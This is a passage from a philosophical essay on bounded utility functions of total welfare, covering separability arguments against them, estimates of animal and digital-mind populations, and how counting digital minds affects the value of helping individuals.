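One weaker version, which Russell calls simple separability, applies only when the options and the background have finitely many possible results. It is consistent with stochastic dominance and strong enough for the argument with 101 lives. Russell doubts that anyone can justify it without also justifying the full principle, since the thought that distant events are irrelevant does not depend on how many ways those events could turn out.

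Wilkinson agrees, and adds that a restriction to finite backgrounds misses the point of the Egyptology objection, since it would let today's choices depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg gamble. The restriction would also rarely be met in practice, because even if someone knew that the value of everything in ancient Egypt lay between 0 and 1,000, that range would contain infinitely many possible values.

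His alternative is separability for independent options. Under this principle, a background must not change how the options rank if knowing how they turn out would tell the agent nothing about the background. The principle doesn't apply to the games H and T, because the distant game depends on the same tosses, so the contradiction disappears. It doesn't apply to the argument with 101 lives either, so Wilkinson needs a different argument for fanaticism.

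He uses a result from Christian Tarsney about very uncertain backgrounds. Suppose the choice is between one good life for certain and a 1% chance of 1,000. The background follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve that falls exponentially on both sides of its peak, with a scale of 200 lives. The sure life makes the difference only if the background falls short of the target total by at most one life. The gamble makes the difference only if it pays off and the background falls short by at most 1,000. Whatever the target, the background is at least 199 times as likely to lie in the wider range as in the narrower one. The gamble therefore adds at least 1.99 times as much to the chance of reaching the target as the sure life does.

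With this background, the gamble is better by stochastic dominance. Since the background is independent of both options, the gamble must also be better without the background. If the background is wide enough and the prize large enough, the same result holds for any probability, however small, which is what fanaticism claims. The background needs long tails, including a chance of very bad totals. Under a normal distribution, almost all totals below a very low target miss it by less than one life, so the sure life is more likely than the gamble to reach that target.

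The exponential function is only an apparent counterexample, although it has an upper bound and its rankings ignore independent backgrounds. Suppose an agent with this function would refuse a gamble however large the prize. A Laplace background can make that gamble dominant only if the background's scale is greater than K. In that case, the bad tail gives every option an expected utility of minus infinity, so the function cannot rank the options even though the gamble still dominates.

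The table shows how each form of separability applies to the illustrative function, the exponential function and a rule that maximises expected total welfare.

| Principle | Backgrounds covered | Illustrative function | Exponential function | Expected total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability for outcomes | Fixed, with certain options | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| Background independence | Fixed, with risky options | Violates | Obeys | Obeys |
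| Simple separability | Uncertain, with finitely many results | Violates | Violates | Obeys |
| Separability for independent options | Uncertain and independent | Violates | Obeys if expectations are finite | No known conflict |
| Full separability | All | Violates | Violates | Fails for some infinite gambles |

### Wilkinson's case for the independent version

Wilkinson needs a reason for separability with independent backgrounds that does not also support the full principle. Caution about risk may provide one. Suppose a distant galaxy will gain a life if a coin lands heads. If an agent bets on the same coin to gain a life nearby, betting on heads gives a total of two lives or none, while betting on tails guarantees exactly one. A cautious agent could reasonably prefer tails, although the two bets are equally good by themselves. The agent cannot hedge this way when the background is independent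 of the bets.

He rejects this justification because it undermines itself. The argument with the Laplace background works for any two options with different expected values, provided the background is wide enough. Separability for independent options and stochastic dominance therefore together imply nearly every verdict of expected value theory, which leaves almost no room for caution.

He also rejects an appeal to the sure-thing principle. On this principle, if X is at least as good as Y given every possible answer to some question, and better given at least one, then X is better overall. His reason is the earlier case of two independent St Petersburg gambles. A fanatic would trade any result of the first for the second, so the principle ranks the second higher, although the two are equally good.

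Wilkinson keeps two other justifications. He finds stochastic dominance and transitivity even more compelling than separability, so he thinks we should keep as much separability as they allow. He also defends a weaker sure-thing principle, the "Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle". It applies only if every answer to the question leaves the agent with the same pair of options, apart from a fixed amount added to all their results. The two St Petersburg gambles do not meet this condition, so the principle is consistent with fanaticism.

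A defender of bounded utility can accept this weaker principle, because maximising the expectation of a bounded function satisfies even the stronger one. To derive separability for independent options from either principle, Wilkinson must also assume that adding a fixed amount of value to every outcome never changes how options rank. He supports this by arguing that differences in value are more fundamental than absolute amounts, and grants that others may disagree. An agent with the illustrative function does disagree, because the amount of welfare that already exists affects which gambles that agent accepts. Wilkinson's argument therefore shows how much follows from the Egyptology intuition, but gives people who don't share that intuition little reason to accept it.

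### The Indology argument

In an earlier argument, Wilkinson (2020, *In defence of fanaticism*) tries to show that rejecting fanaticism is irrational as well as strange. He argues that people who reject it may have to make judgements they know they would abandon if they learned more. His example, as Russell presents it, is the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less than they do about Egypt.

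Suppose an agent rejects fanaticism but thinks that a known amount of background welfare never affects which option is better. The agent does not prefer some long shot to a sure benefit. Total welfare in the Indus Valley is independent of both options, and its probability distribution is wide enough that the long shot stochastically dominates the sure benefit once the valley is included. The agent must then prefer the long shot. But the agent also knows that years of excavation would reveal a definite figure for the valley's welfare and that, whatever the figure, the long shot would not be better. Wilkinson finds this inconsistency more absurd than fanaticism.

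The illustrative function avoids the inconsistency because a known background can affect its rankings. The agent would choose the long shot for some background sizes, so the excavation could change the decision. But this means the agent should be willing to sacrifice something for the excavation. Take the earlier choice between a sure million good lives and a 10^-8 chance of 10^20, and suppose the agent thinks the background is equally likely to contain 10^11 good lives or 10^15 more than that. Without further information, the agent takes the sure million. Knowing the background would let the agent switch to the long shot in the larger world, and this is worth giving up about eleven good lives. Many people would find it hard to defend that sacrifice for information about beings whom neither option affects.

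Russell replies that fanatics cannot use the Indology argument. The argument relies on a reflection principle, which says that if X is not better than Y given any answer to a question, X is not better than Y overall. Consider two independent St Petersburg gambles, where each prize in the second is one life larger than the matching prize in the first. The second gamble is better by stochastic dominance. But it always pays a finite amount, and a fanatic prefers the first gamble to any finite amount. The second gamble is therefore not better given any of its possible results, so by the reflection principle it is not better overall. This contradicts stochastic dominance, so anyone who accepts both principles has to reject fanaticism. An agent who maximises the expected value of a bounded utility function can accept both.

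Russell also sees a smaller problem. Some people think that a wilderness hike and a moving one-person show are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a bet gives a hike and a free sticker on heads, and the show on tails. It is better than the same bet without the sticker, which is as good as a bet that gives the show on heads and the hike on tails. So the bet with the sticker should be better than this swapped bet. But given heads, the agent compares a hike and a sticker with the show, and given tails, the show with a hike. Neither comparison favours the bet with the sticker, so the reflection principle implies that it is not better. Russell would rather deny that the hike and the show are incomparable, but he does not want his argument to depend on that.

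### Does the unaffected past cancel out?

One reply is that the past should drop out of the comparison because it is the same whichever option the agent chooses. This holds for small, certain benefits, because the background reduces their value in the same proportion.

The reply fails for gambles. Subtracting the utility of the background, u(b), from the utility of every outcome doesn't change how the agent ranks the options. The background still affects the remaining differences, u(b + x) − u(b), because the utility curve has a different shape at different totals, so an agent with the illustrative function takes the sure million lives in the small world and the long shot in the large one. Applying the bounded function to x alone would remove the background, but it would limit the value of the difference the agent makes instead of how good the world can be.

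Subtraction helps even less when the agent is uncertain about the past. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians describe a long and happy past but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. The agent must choose between an option that modestly benefits everyone alive if the official history is true and one that benefits only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

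Suppose total welfare apart from this choice is about 10^15 good lives if the official history is true and 10^11 if the conspiracy theory is true. Suppose also that the conspiracy theory has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. The first option adds 10^9 good lives if the official history is true, and the second adds 10^7 if the conspiracy theory is true. An agent with the illustrative function values the second option about eight times as much, although it would do a hundredth as much good and will almost certainly do none. The agent's choice depends on its doubts about the past, even though neither option changes the past.

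### Do fanatical theories have the same problem?

Another reply is that everyone must accept some dependence on the background. Given stochastic dominance, no theory based only on the number of good lives can satisfy full separability. A fanatic has to rank games H and T differently depending on what is happening in a distant galaxy. Russell thinks this should make us less confident in our intuitions about separability generally, including in the cases that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

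This weakens the objection, but the fanatic violates separability only in more complicated cases. The fanatic's violation requires a gamble with infinitely many possible results and a background correlated with that gamble. An agent with the illustrative function violates separability even when the background is fixed and known and the choice is between a sure benefit and a single long shot. An agent with the exponential function is an intermediate case, because its violation requires a correlated background but only finitely many possible results.

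However, infinite gambles cannot safely be dismissed as imaginary. Wilkinson suggests that a rational agent may have to give some probability to Nefertiti's game, and Russell thinks there are infinitely many live possibilities for what our universe is like. Russell argues that once such possibilities are included, maximising expected total welfare leaves many comparisons unsettled and loses much of the simplicity that made it attractive. Bounded utility still satisfies the reflection principle in these cases, but Russell does not endorse it and considers every consistent position strange.

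### Accepting the dependence

The most direct reply is to accept that the value of helping someone depends on how many others there are. In some of the cases used against bounded utility, this dependence looks like ordinary caution. The agent who chooses B over C is hedging, because C helps only when the world already contains an enormous number of good lives, and B helps only when it might otherwise contain none. Someone who thinks it especially important that the world contain at least some good lives could find that choice reasonable, although C's trillionfold advantage in both size and probability makes it hard to accept.

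Caution does not explain why a fixed background population affects the choice, because that population offers no protection if a long shot fails. A defender of bounded utility has to say instead that a million lives matter less, relative to a chance of 10^20 lives, in a world that already contains 10^15. This is easier to believe if goodness itself has a limit than if the bound only represents an attitude to risk. On the second view, the agent's willingness to take risks depends on how well strangers fare, even though this does not change how much good is at stake.

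The defender could also raise the bound's scale, K, so that only inconceivably large background populations make a difference. If K were 10^20 instead of 10^12, adding 10^15 digital lives would hardly affect any ranking. The agent would then choose the same way in the small and large worlds, but in both it would give up the sure million lives for the one-in-a-hundred-million gamble.

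## How much welfare there may already be, and how much digital minds could add

Raising K protects an agent from background effects only if K is large compared with the welfare that actually exists, and nobody knows how much that is. The illustrative figure of 10^11 good lives without digital minds is about the number of humans who have ever lived, counting every life as good. It leaves out animals, any life on other planets and everyone still to come. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) estimates how large these other populations might be.

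### Animals and life elsewhere

At least 10^11 wild mammals are alive today, and past numbers were probably similar or larger, since humans have taken over so much of their habitat. Tarsney and Thomas assume that one in ten dies each year, which gives 10^11 × 0.1 × 6.6 × 10^7 = 6.6 × 10^17 mammals over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. The true death rate is almost certainly higher, which would make the total larger. For all vertebrates, they use the same death rate with 10^13 animals alive at once, mostly fish, over 500 million years, which gives 5 × 10^20.

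These are numbers of animals, but a bounded function of total welfare depends on the amount of welfare. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested counting a mouse as one fiftieth of a person. If mice are typical, this makes the mammals equivalent to about 10^16 people. Weighting them instead by lifespan and by number of neurons in the cortex (humans have about 2,875 times as many as mice) reduces this to about 10^13, which is still a thousand times the present human population. Tarsney and Thomas note that such weights seem to conflict with giving everyone's interests equal consideration.

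The total also depends on how good these lives were. Most small animals die very young, so Tarsney and Thomas think their average welfare is probably close to zero, and plausibly below it. For illustration, the table uses an average of one hundredth of a good human life. It shows how much 10^15 good digital lives would then reduce the value of one more unit of welfare, using the illustrative function with K set to 10^12.

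| Who counts before the digital minds arrive | Total welfare in good human lives | Fall in marginal value when they arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 10^11 | 830,000-fold |
| Humans, and mammals weighted by neurons and lifespan | 3.3 × 10^11 | 570,000-fold |
| Humans, and mammals weighted at 1/50 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 72-fold |
| Humans, and mammals without weights | 6.6 × 10^15 | 1.3-fold |
| Humans, and vertebrates without weights | 5 × 10^18 | almost none |

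In the last two rows, digital minds make little difference because animals already bring utility close to its upper bound. Helping a person in the world with unweighted mammals adds about one 36-millionth as much utility as helping the same person in the humans-only world. The objection that bounded utility could let digital minds make human welfare nearly worthless therefore applies to prehistoric mammals too. If the average animal life was slightly bad, total welfare might instead be negative, and good digital lives would first bring it back towards zero.

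Future humans could also bring total value close to the bound without any digital minds. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, 10^15 people will live over the next ten million years. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that 10^17 could live before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now.

Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in their estimates for the rest of the universe than in those for animals. We could in principle reach about 20 billion of the roughly 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe. Astronomers have not detected the curvature that a small universe would have, which suggests that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part, or about 150 times as large as the part we could reach. If life has arisen independently in many places, at least 99% of it is therefore beyond our reach. Tarsney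 and Thomas also don't think anyone can say whether members of an advanced alien civilisation would live well or badly.

Counting only lives in the part of the future that the agent could affect would leave these beings out, but the background would still include at least 10^12 wild animals if only mammals are counted, or 10^14 if all vertebrates are. This is because most choices will barely change the number of wild animals at each level of welfare over the next century, even if they change which individuals are born. The restriction also means that people living at different times count different sets of lives. Tarsney and Thomas show that two such people can then end up with an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have had, even if they share the same theory and information.

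### The theorem of Tarsney and Thomas

Tarsney and Thomas use their estimates to apply a theorem about non-additive theories of a world's value. An additive theory gives each life a value that depends only on that life's welfare, and adds up these values. In total utilitarianism, the value of a life is its welfare. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount c from each life's welfare, so adding someone whose welfare is below c makes the world worse. Average utilitarianism is not additive, because the effect of adding a life depends on how well off everyone else is.

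With a large enough background, however, average utilitarianism ranks options as critical-level utilitarianism does, with c equal to the average welfare of the background. Suppose an option results in a group X with total welfare T, and the background Z has average welfare c. Writing |X| and |Z| for the number of beings in each, the average over everyone is

c + (T − c|X|)/(|X| + |Z|).

The numerator is the value that critical-level utilitarianism assigns to X. When Z is very large, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the option with the largest numerator also has the highest average.

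A background population can change which option average utilitarianism favours even if it is smaller than the groups being compared. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and an agent can either raise them all to 2 or create more people at 1.5. Suppose the second option would create a trillion people. With no background population, the averages are 2 and about 1.495, so average utilitarianism favours helping the existing people. If there are also 3.5 billion beings with a welfare of zero, the averages are about 1.481 and 1.490, so average utilitarianism favours creating the trillion people, as does total utilitarianism, which is critical-level utilitarianism with c at zero.

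How large the background population must be depends on the options being compared, so no single background makes the two theories agree in every case. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other theories. Variable value views, which multiply average welfare by a bounded function of population size, also converge to critical-level utilitarianism. Various theories that value equality converge to prioritarianism, an additive theory that gives extra weight to benefits for the badly off.

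One exception is geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, which ranks everyone from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight given to the person before them. When the background population is large, it can favour a tiny benefit to one person over an astronomical benefit to someone slightly better off. Tarsney and Thomas describe one of the view's implications as crazy.

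### What the theorem implies for bounded utility

Some of these theories, such as average and variable value views, have an upper bound if there is a limit to how good a single life can be. The theorem covers both views, so a theory with an upper bound can still converge to an additive one.

None of the results above concerns a bounded function of total welfare. Such a function ranks outcomes that are certain to occur in the same order as total utilitarianism, so no theorem is needed to show that they agree. The two can disagree only about gambles, where it matters how much better one outcome is than another.

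Tarsney and Thomas also define cardinal convergence, in which two theories come to agree about the relative sizes of differences in value as the background grows. Two such theories rank a pair of gambles the same way by expected value if the background is certain to be large enough and each gamble has finitely many possible results. The illustrative function converges cardinally to total utilitarianism because the value it assigns to benefits gets closer to being proportional to their size as the background grows.

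The exponential function compares benefits in the same way at every background, so its ranking of gambles never converges to that of total utilitarianism. The theorem can therefore apply to one function of total welfare but not to another with the same upper bound.

Tarsney and Thomas apply their result to existential catastrophes, such as human extinction. They calculate an exchange rate between the average welfare of the present generation and the probability of catastrophe. At a rate of 2, cutting the probability by 0.001 is worth giving up 0.002 units of average welfare. In their example, the chance of catastrophe is 50%, ten billion people are alive with a welfare of 1, and 10^17 future people would have a welfare of 2. The table adds figures for the illustrative function, with one unit equal to one good life.

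| Theory | Background | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | none | 2 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^13 beings with welfare 0 | 4,000 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^20 beings with welfare 0 | 20 million |
| Total utilitarianism | any | 20 million |
| Illustrative bounded function | total welfare 0 | 200 |
| Illustrative bounded function | 10^15 good lives | 200,000 |

Beings with zero welfare change the verdicts of average utilitarianism because they increase the number of lives in the average. They don't affect the illustrative function, which depends only on total welfare. So if the average animal life is neither good nor bad, the enormous number of past animals matters a great deal to someone who cares about average welfare, but not to someone whose utility is a bounded function of total welfare.

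### An infinite universe

All these calculations assume a finite universe, but Tarsney and Thomas consider an infinite universe with infinitely many beings with welfare a real possibility. If the total welfare is infinitely good, a bounded function assigns it the maximum utility whatever the agent does, so saving a billion people adds no utility. If there are infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, the total may depend on the order in which one adds them, so the function has no definite total to convert into utility.

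An agent who is unsure whether the universe is infinite may still get some guidance. Suppose total welfare must be either finite or positively infinite. The infinite case contributes the same utility to every option, so the agent ranks the options as if the universe were certainly finite. The agent does this even if it is 99.9% sure that the universe is infinite, which seems an odd way to treat the evidence.

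Tarsney and Thomas suggest another way to compare two infinite populations that differ in only finitely many lives, by evaluating only those lives with the additive theory that applies in the limit as the background population grows. For average utilitarianism, this requires an average welfare level for the infinite background, and it is unclear how to define one.

The result of extending the idea to bounded functions of total welfare depends on the function. For the illustrative function, the limiting rule is to maximise the expected welfare of the beings the agent can affect. This has no upper bound, so fanaticism returns. For the exponential function, provided the welfare x that the agent can affect is never negative, the limiting rule is to maximise the expectation of 1 − exp(−x/K), which is still bounded. In an infinite universe, then, whether the bound gives any protection against tiny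 chances of enormous prizes depends on how quickly the curve flattens.

### Forecasts of digital welfare

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad asked how many years after the first digital mind it would take for the welfare capacity of all digital minds existing at one time to match that of various numbers of humans. Welfare capacity here means how much a being can be benefited or harmed in a morally significant way.

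The median answers were one year to match a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. For these medians, Caviola and Saad counted "never" as 10,000 years. The averages exclude those answers but are still much longer, at 89 years for a billion and 498 for a trillion, because a few participants expected very slow growth.

Participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, although their median probability for any digital mind by then was only 40%. One participant pointed out that if digital minds arrive that soon, they are presumably easy to make, so more should follow quickly. However, participants counted only minds with at least roughly human welfare capacity, which leaves out possibly very many simpler ones.

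Much of the reasoning concerned computing power. One argument was that a digital mind might need about 10^15 operations per second, roughly what the human brain is thought to perform. A trillion of them would need 10^27, and that much effective computing power may already exist when the first one appears. Participants also gave reasons to expect slower growth, including weak demand, limited energy and government restrictions. Several said the question about a trillion humans was especially speculative.

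Digital minds with a capacity for welfare could also fare well or badly. Participants rated the likely net welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median was 5 and the average 4.4, while a fifth expected it to be negative. Optimists thought developers might design digital minds to be happy, perhaps because happy ones would work better. Pessimists expected neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training.

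A later forecast is far lower. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) counts AI systems that show enough of five observable traits, without addressing whether they are conscious. The traits are stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. Shiller makes one estimate from the uses people might have for such systems and another from the likely supply of computer chips.

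| Year | Median estimate from uses | 97.5th percentile from uses | Moderate estimate from chips | Optimistic estimate from chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 510 million |
| 2040 | 560 million | 43 billion | 1.7 billion | 110 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion | 280 billion |

The estimates from chips assume that digital minds receive 0.01% of the relevant computing power in the moderate case and 0.1% in the optimistic one. Shiller expects demand to be the main limit on how many digital minds there are. In the median forecast, most are companions, assistants and game characters. Much larger populations are possible if digital minds replace office staff, or if people run simulations full of digital characters. These scenarios are unlikely, but they account for most of the average forecast.

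The two sets of figures do not directly contradict each other because they measure different things. Survey respondents estimated welfare capacity on the assumption that conscious systems arrive by 2040, while Shiller counts systems that may not be conscious. Shiller's approach depends less on guesses about machine experience, so it is better for estimating how many systems people will build, but not how much welfare those systems will have.

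Neither forecast comes close to 10^15 good lives in the next few decades. If a good life lasts a century, Shiller's highest figure of 280 billion minds would produce about 2.8 billion good lives' worth of welfare a year, assuming that all of them are conscious and live as well as a fortunate human. At that rate, adding 10^12 good lives would take about 350 years, and adding 10^15 would take about 350,000. A population with the welfare capacity of a trillion humans would take 100,000 years to add 10^15. But if its capacity grew a thousandfold, to that of 10^15 humans, it could add that many good lives in a century. Tarsney and Thomas also cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread across many stars could support 10^52 lives of a hundred subjective years each.

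### Models, instances and conversations

It is unclear what counts as one digital mind. A company may train one model, run it on thousands of computers and use each computer for many conversations at once. Counting by hardware fails when the same machine runs several different models, and counting by software is difficult when people can copy a system or split it into versions that develop separately. Shiller counts the roles that systems play for their users, so one model that acts as a friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds. Caviola and Saad looked for a suitable rule but found none, so they let participants decide for themselves.

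For a bounded function of total welfare, the number of minds matters only if it changes the amount of welfare. If each of a hundred conversations contains a small amount of pleasure, the total is the same whether one subject has all of it or a hundred subjects have a little each. The rule for counting minds does affect welfare estimates that assume one good life per mind, and it determines which systems reach a threshold such as human-level welfare capacity. One participant in the survey thought that current language models might already have a lot of experience in total, but scattered in small amounts across very many brief moments.

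Deciding how to count exact copies is harder. Suppose 10^12 different digital lives each exist in a thousand identical copies, making 10^15 lives in total. If every copy is a separate person, the illustrative function puts the marginal value of welfare at 1/830,000 of its value in the small world. If identical copies are one person whose experiences count only once, they add only 10^12 good lives, and marginal value remains more than a quarter of its small-world value.

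One could measure computation instead of counting individuals, but would then have to decide how much welfare a given amount of computation produces. Shiller also tries weighting each system by its hours of use and by how strongly it shows the five traits. Simulated characters, which may be numerous but exist only briefly, then count for much less, and virtual friends and robot pets make up most of the median forecast.

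### Beings with superhuman welfare

A small number of digital minds could also have a great deal of welfare. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. This resembles Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it.

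Digital minds could gain more from the same resources by running faster and copying easily. They may also need few resources to stay alive. If the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Designers could also remove the boredom and tolerance that make human pleasures fade.

More speculatively, digital minds might feel pleasures more intense than any human can. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal or mating improves those chances nearly as much per second. Designers of digital minds would not have to copy this imbalance.

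If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a digital mind could gain welfare by wanting something trivially easy to satisfy, such as for there to be at least fourteen stars. Some theories exclude unreasonable desires, but Shulman and Bostrom think that designers could also give digital minds ordinary desires, such as for friendship and knowledge, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources. Giving digital minds superhumanly strong desires is more problematic, because standard utility theory measures the strength of a desire only against the same agent's other desires. Comparing the strength of desires between agents requires a further assumption.

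Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries from "super-patients", beings whose higher moral status would make their interests count for more than equally strong human interests. It is controversial whether such a status is possible. If it is, someone with a bounded utility function must decide whether to multiply welfare by moral status before adding it to the total. Multiplying would bring the world's value closer to the bound without improving anyone's life.

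The illustrative function depends only on total welfare, so a trillion beings with a thousand good lives' worth of welfare each would have the same effect as 10^15 beings with one each. A bound also doesn't remove Nozick's problem. If one being would gain more from a resource than everyone else would lose, giving it the resource still increases total welfare, and therefore utility.

Caviola and Saad asked participants what share of digital welfare would belong to minds with more than a thousand times human capacity, ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. Some participants doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, or that "a thousand times human capacity" means anything definite. Others thought that if any such beings existed, they would probably have most of the welfare.

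## One digital mind, and all of them together

Someone who says that AI welfare matters may mean that helping a single digital mind is worth a great deal, or that a great deal depends on how digital minds fare as a whole. If utility is total welfare, the two claims go together, because the stake for a thousand minds is a thousand times the stake for one. Under a bounded function, a great deal can depend on how digital minds fare as a whole even if helping a single one is not worth a great deal.

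In the large world, which has 10^15 good digital lives and 10^11 others, one more unit of welfare for one digital mind adds about 10^-18 to utility. Multiplying that by 10^15 gives 0.001. But together the digital lives raise utility from 0.091 to 0.999, and that increase of 0.908 is about 910 times as large. The smaller figure comes from treating each life as the last one added to a world that already contains all the others. The larger figure includes the welfare added where the curve is steep.

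A forum post written for Arb Research, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, finds a related confusion in Shulman and Bostrom's paper. A super-beneficiary is supposed to be a single being, but the first way they list to create one is fast copying. The post objects that large numbers of digital minds are not evidence that they use resources better than humans do, either individually or as a group. It allows that the passage may be in the wrong part of the paper.

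Shulman and Bostrom write that numbers increase "the collective strength of their claims". Under the illustrative function, this is true only up to a point, and each mind's own claim gets weaker. If the digital population grows from 10^13 good lives to 10^15, their combined value rises from 0.82 to 0.91, while the value of giving any one of them one more unit falls about 8,000-fold.

### Decisions about all digital minds

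Few choices determine how every human fares, but such choices may be common for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners could delete a mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition, so there might be huge numbers of short-lived minds built from the same few designs. Whoever chooses the design, or the rule for deleting minds, could then determine how all of them fare.

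The stakes of such a decision depend on the alternatives. The table starts with 10^11 good lives and 10^15 neutral digital ones, and every digital life then improves in steps.

| Welfare of each digital life | Total welfare added by this step | Utility added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.001 | 10^12 | 0.433 |
| From 0.001 to 0.01 | 9 × 10^12 | 0.386 |
| From 0.01 to 0.1 | 9 × 10^13 | 0.080 |
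| From 0.1 to 1 | 9 × 10^14 | 0.009 |

The last step adds 90% of the value under an unbounded sum, but 1% under the illustrative function. Under the illustrative function, nearly half the value comes from the first step, which makes each life a thousandth as good as a good human life. An agent with this function would therefore care a great deal about whether digital lives are slightly good or neutral, and much less about whether they are mediocre or excellent.

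Dividing resources between humans and machines is another decision of this kind. According to the forum post, Shulman and Bostrom tentatively suggest that in a world with very many digital minds, humans with 0.01% of resources might do 90% as well as humans with everything. Suppose the other 99.99% would support 10^15 good digital lives. If humans keep everything, utility is 0.091. If they keep only 0.01%, it is 0.999. The welfare humans give up, equal to that of 10^10 good lives, would have raised this by only about 10^-8.

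The post criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for not explaining the 90% figure, and suggests that it comes from diminishing returns to resources. Diminishing returns mean that a rich person may get little extra welfare from extra resources. The bound is a separate effect that makes extra welfare add little utility, even when it goes to someone who badly needs it.

### The order of counting

How much of the world's utility comes from humans and how much from digital minds depends on which group one counts first. Here the 10^11 lives in the case without digital minds stand for the humans.

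| Method | Human share | Digital share | Digital share as a multiple of the human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative function, humans first | 0.091 | 0.908 | about 10 |
| Illustrative function, digital minds first | 0.0000001 | 0.999 | about 10 million |
| Unbounded sum, either order | 10^11 | 10^15 | 10,000 |

Whichever group is counted first gets the steep part of the curve. If humans are counted first, a bound seems to protect their importance, because the digital minds then have only ten times the human share instead of 10,000 times. But the same bound seems to make humans almost worthless if they are counted last.

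The function depends only on the total, so it gives no reason to choose either order. Humans did come first in time, but giving them credit for that would add a rule that earlier welfare counts for more than later welfare. Such a rule would also favour the ancient Egyptians over people alive today.

Averaging over the possible orders doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on how one groups the lives. Game theorists use this method, the Shapley value, to divide the credit for a joint result. If humans and digital minds are the two parties, the average gives digital minds about 21 times the human share. But if every good life is a separate party, all lives get equal credit by symmetry, and the ratio is 10,000 again.

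The shares are unstable because the contributions overlap. Removing the humans from the large world lowers utility by 0.0000001, and removing the digital minds lowers it by 0.908. Removing both lowers it by 0.999, 0.091 more than the two losses combined. Either group would provide that 0.091 if the other were absent, so it can't be credited to one group in particular.

An actual choice usually removes the ambiguity by fixing which lives are in the background. If the humans will exist anyway and the question is whether to create the digital population, 0.908 is at stake. If the digital minds will flourish anyway and the question is whether 10^11 humans get good lives, only 0.0000001 is at stake.

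The second figure is alarming because it covers about as many lives as humanity has had so far, but it would be the same for any 10^11 of the digital lives. The digital population could be split into 10,000 groups of that size, each of which would add 0.0000001 if counted last. Saturation therefore lowers the value of helping machines as much as that of helping humans. Only a different function, such as one with separate bounds for humans and machines, would treat them differently.

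### Digital minds that may exist later

Future digital minds count as part of the background population for a choice made today, just as past lives do. If 10^15 good digital lives were certain to come, a unit of welfare for a person alive now would already be worth 830,000 times less than in a world without them.

The effect is much smaller if those lives might never exist. If they have a 50% chance of existing, whatever the agent does, the expected value of helping someone today is the average of 8.3 × 10^-13 and 10^-18, which is about half what it would be without the digital minds. If the chance is 90%, the expected value falls to about a tenth of what it would be without them, and if it is 99.9%, to about a thousandth. Nearly all the remaining value comes from the possibility that the digital minds never exist.

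Using the expected number of digital lives instead would be a mistake. A 50% chance of 10^15 lives means an expected 5 × 10^14, and a background population of that size would suggest a 200,000-fold fall in the value of helping someone. One has to average the values from the two possible worlds rather than their populations, because the curve is much steeper in the world without digital minds.

The prospect of digital minds therefore lowers the value of helping people today, but not dramatically unless those minds are nearly certain to exist. This discount doesn't change how the agent ranks small, certain benefits that would be the same with or without digital minds, but it does matter for benefits that depend on whether digital minds exist. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the agent would rather give one unit of benefit that arrives only if there are no digital minds than 1,000 units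 that arrive only if there are.

The agent also has no reason to prevent good digital lives so that helping people now would add more utility. Preventing them would lower utility from 0.999 to 0.091, and no small benefit to a living person could make up for that.

### Better for each mind, worse overall

Decisions about many minds at once also reveal a conflict between bounded utility and ex ante Pareto. According to this principle, which applies before the outcome is known, one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Utilitarians often use the principle against theories that give extra weight to equality or to the worst off. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that utilitarians cannot keep the principle if they maximise the expectation of a bounded function of total welfare.

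Suppose an operator can either give every mind in a group one unit of welfare for certain, or toss a single coin for the whole group, so that every mind gets 2.1 units on heads and nothing on tails. Another 10^11 good lives exist whichever option the operator chooses. The toss gives each mind an expected 1.05 units, so if more expected welfare is better for a being, the toss is better for every mind in the group.

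For a thousand minds, an agent with the illustrative function chooses the toss, because the curve is almost straight over such a short distance. For 10^12 minds, the agent refuses the toss because its expected utility is 0.39 (0.69 on heads, 0.09 on tails), while the sure unit gives 0.52. The agent switches from the toss to the sure unit when the group reaches about 52 billion.

A larger prize helps less and less. With 10^12 minds, the agent accepts the toss only if heads would give each of them more than 22 units. Above 1.1 × 10^12 minds, no prize is large enough. The sure unit then closes more than half the gap between current utility and the ceiling, and even a half chance of closing the whole gap is worth only half of it.

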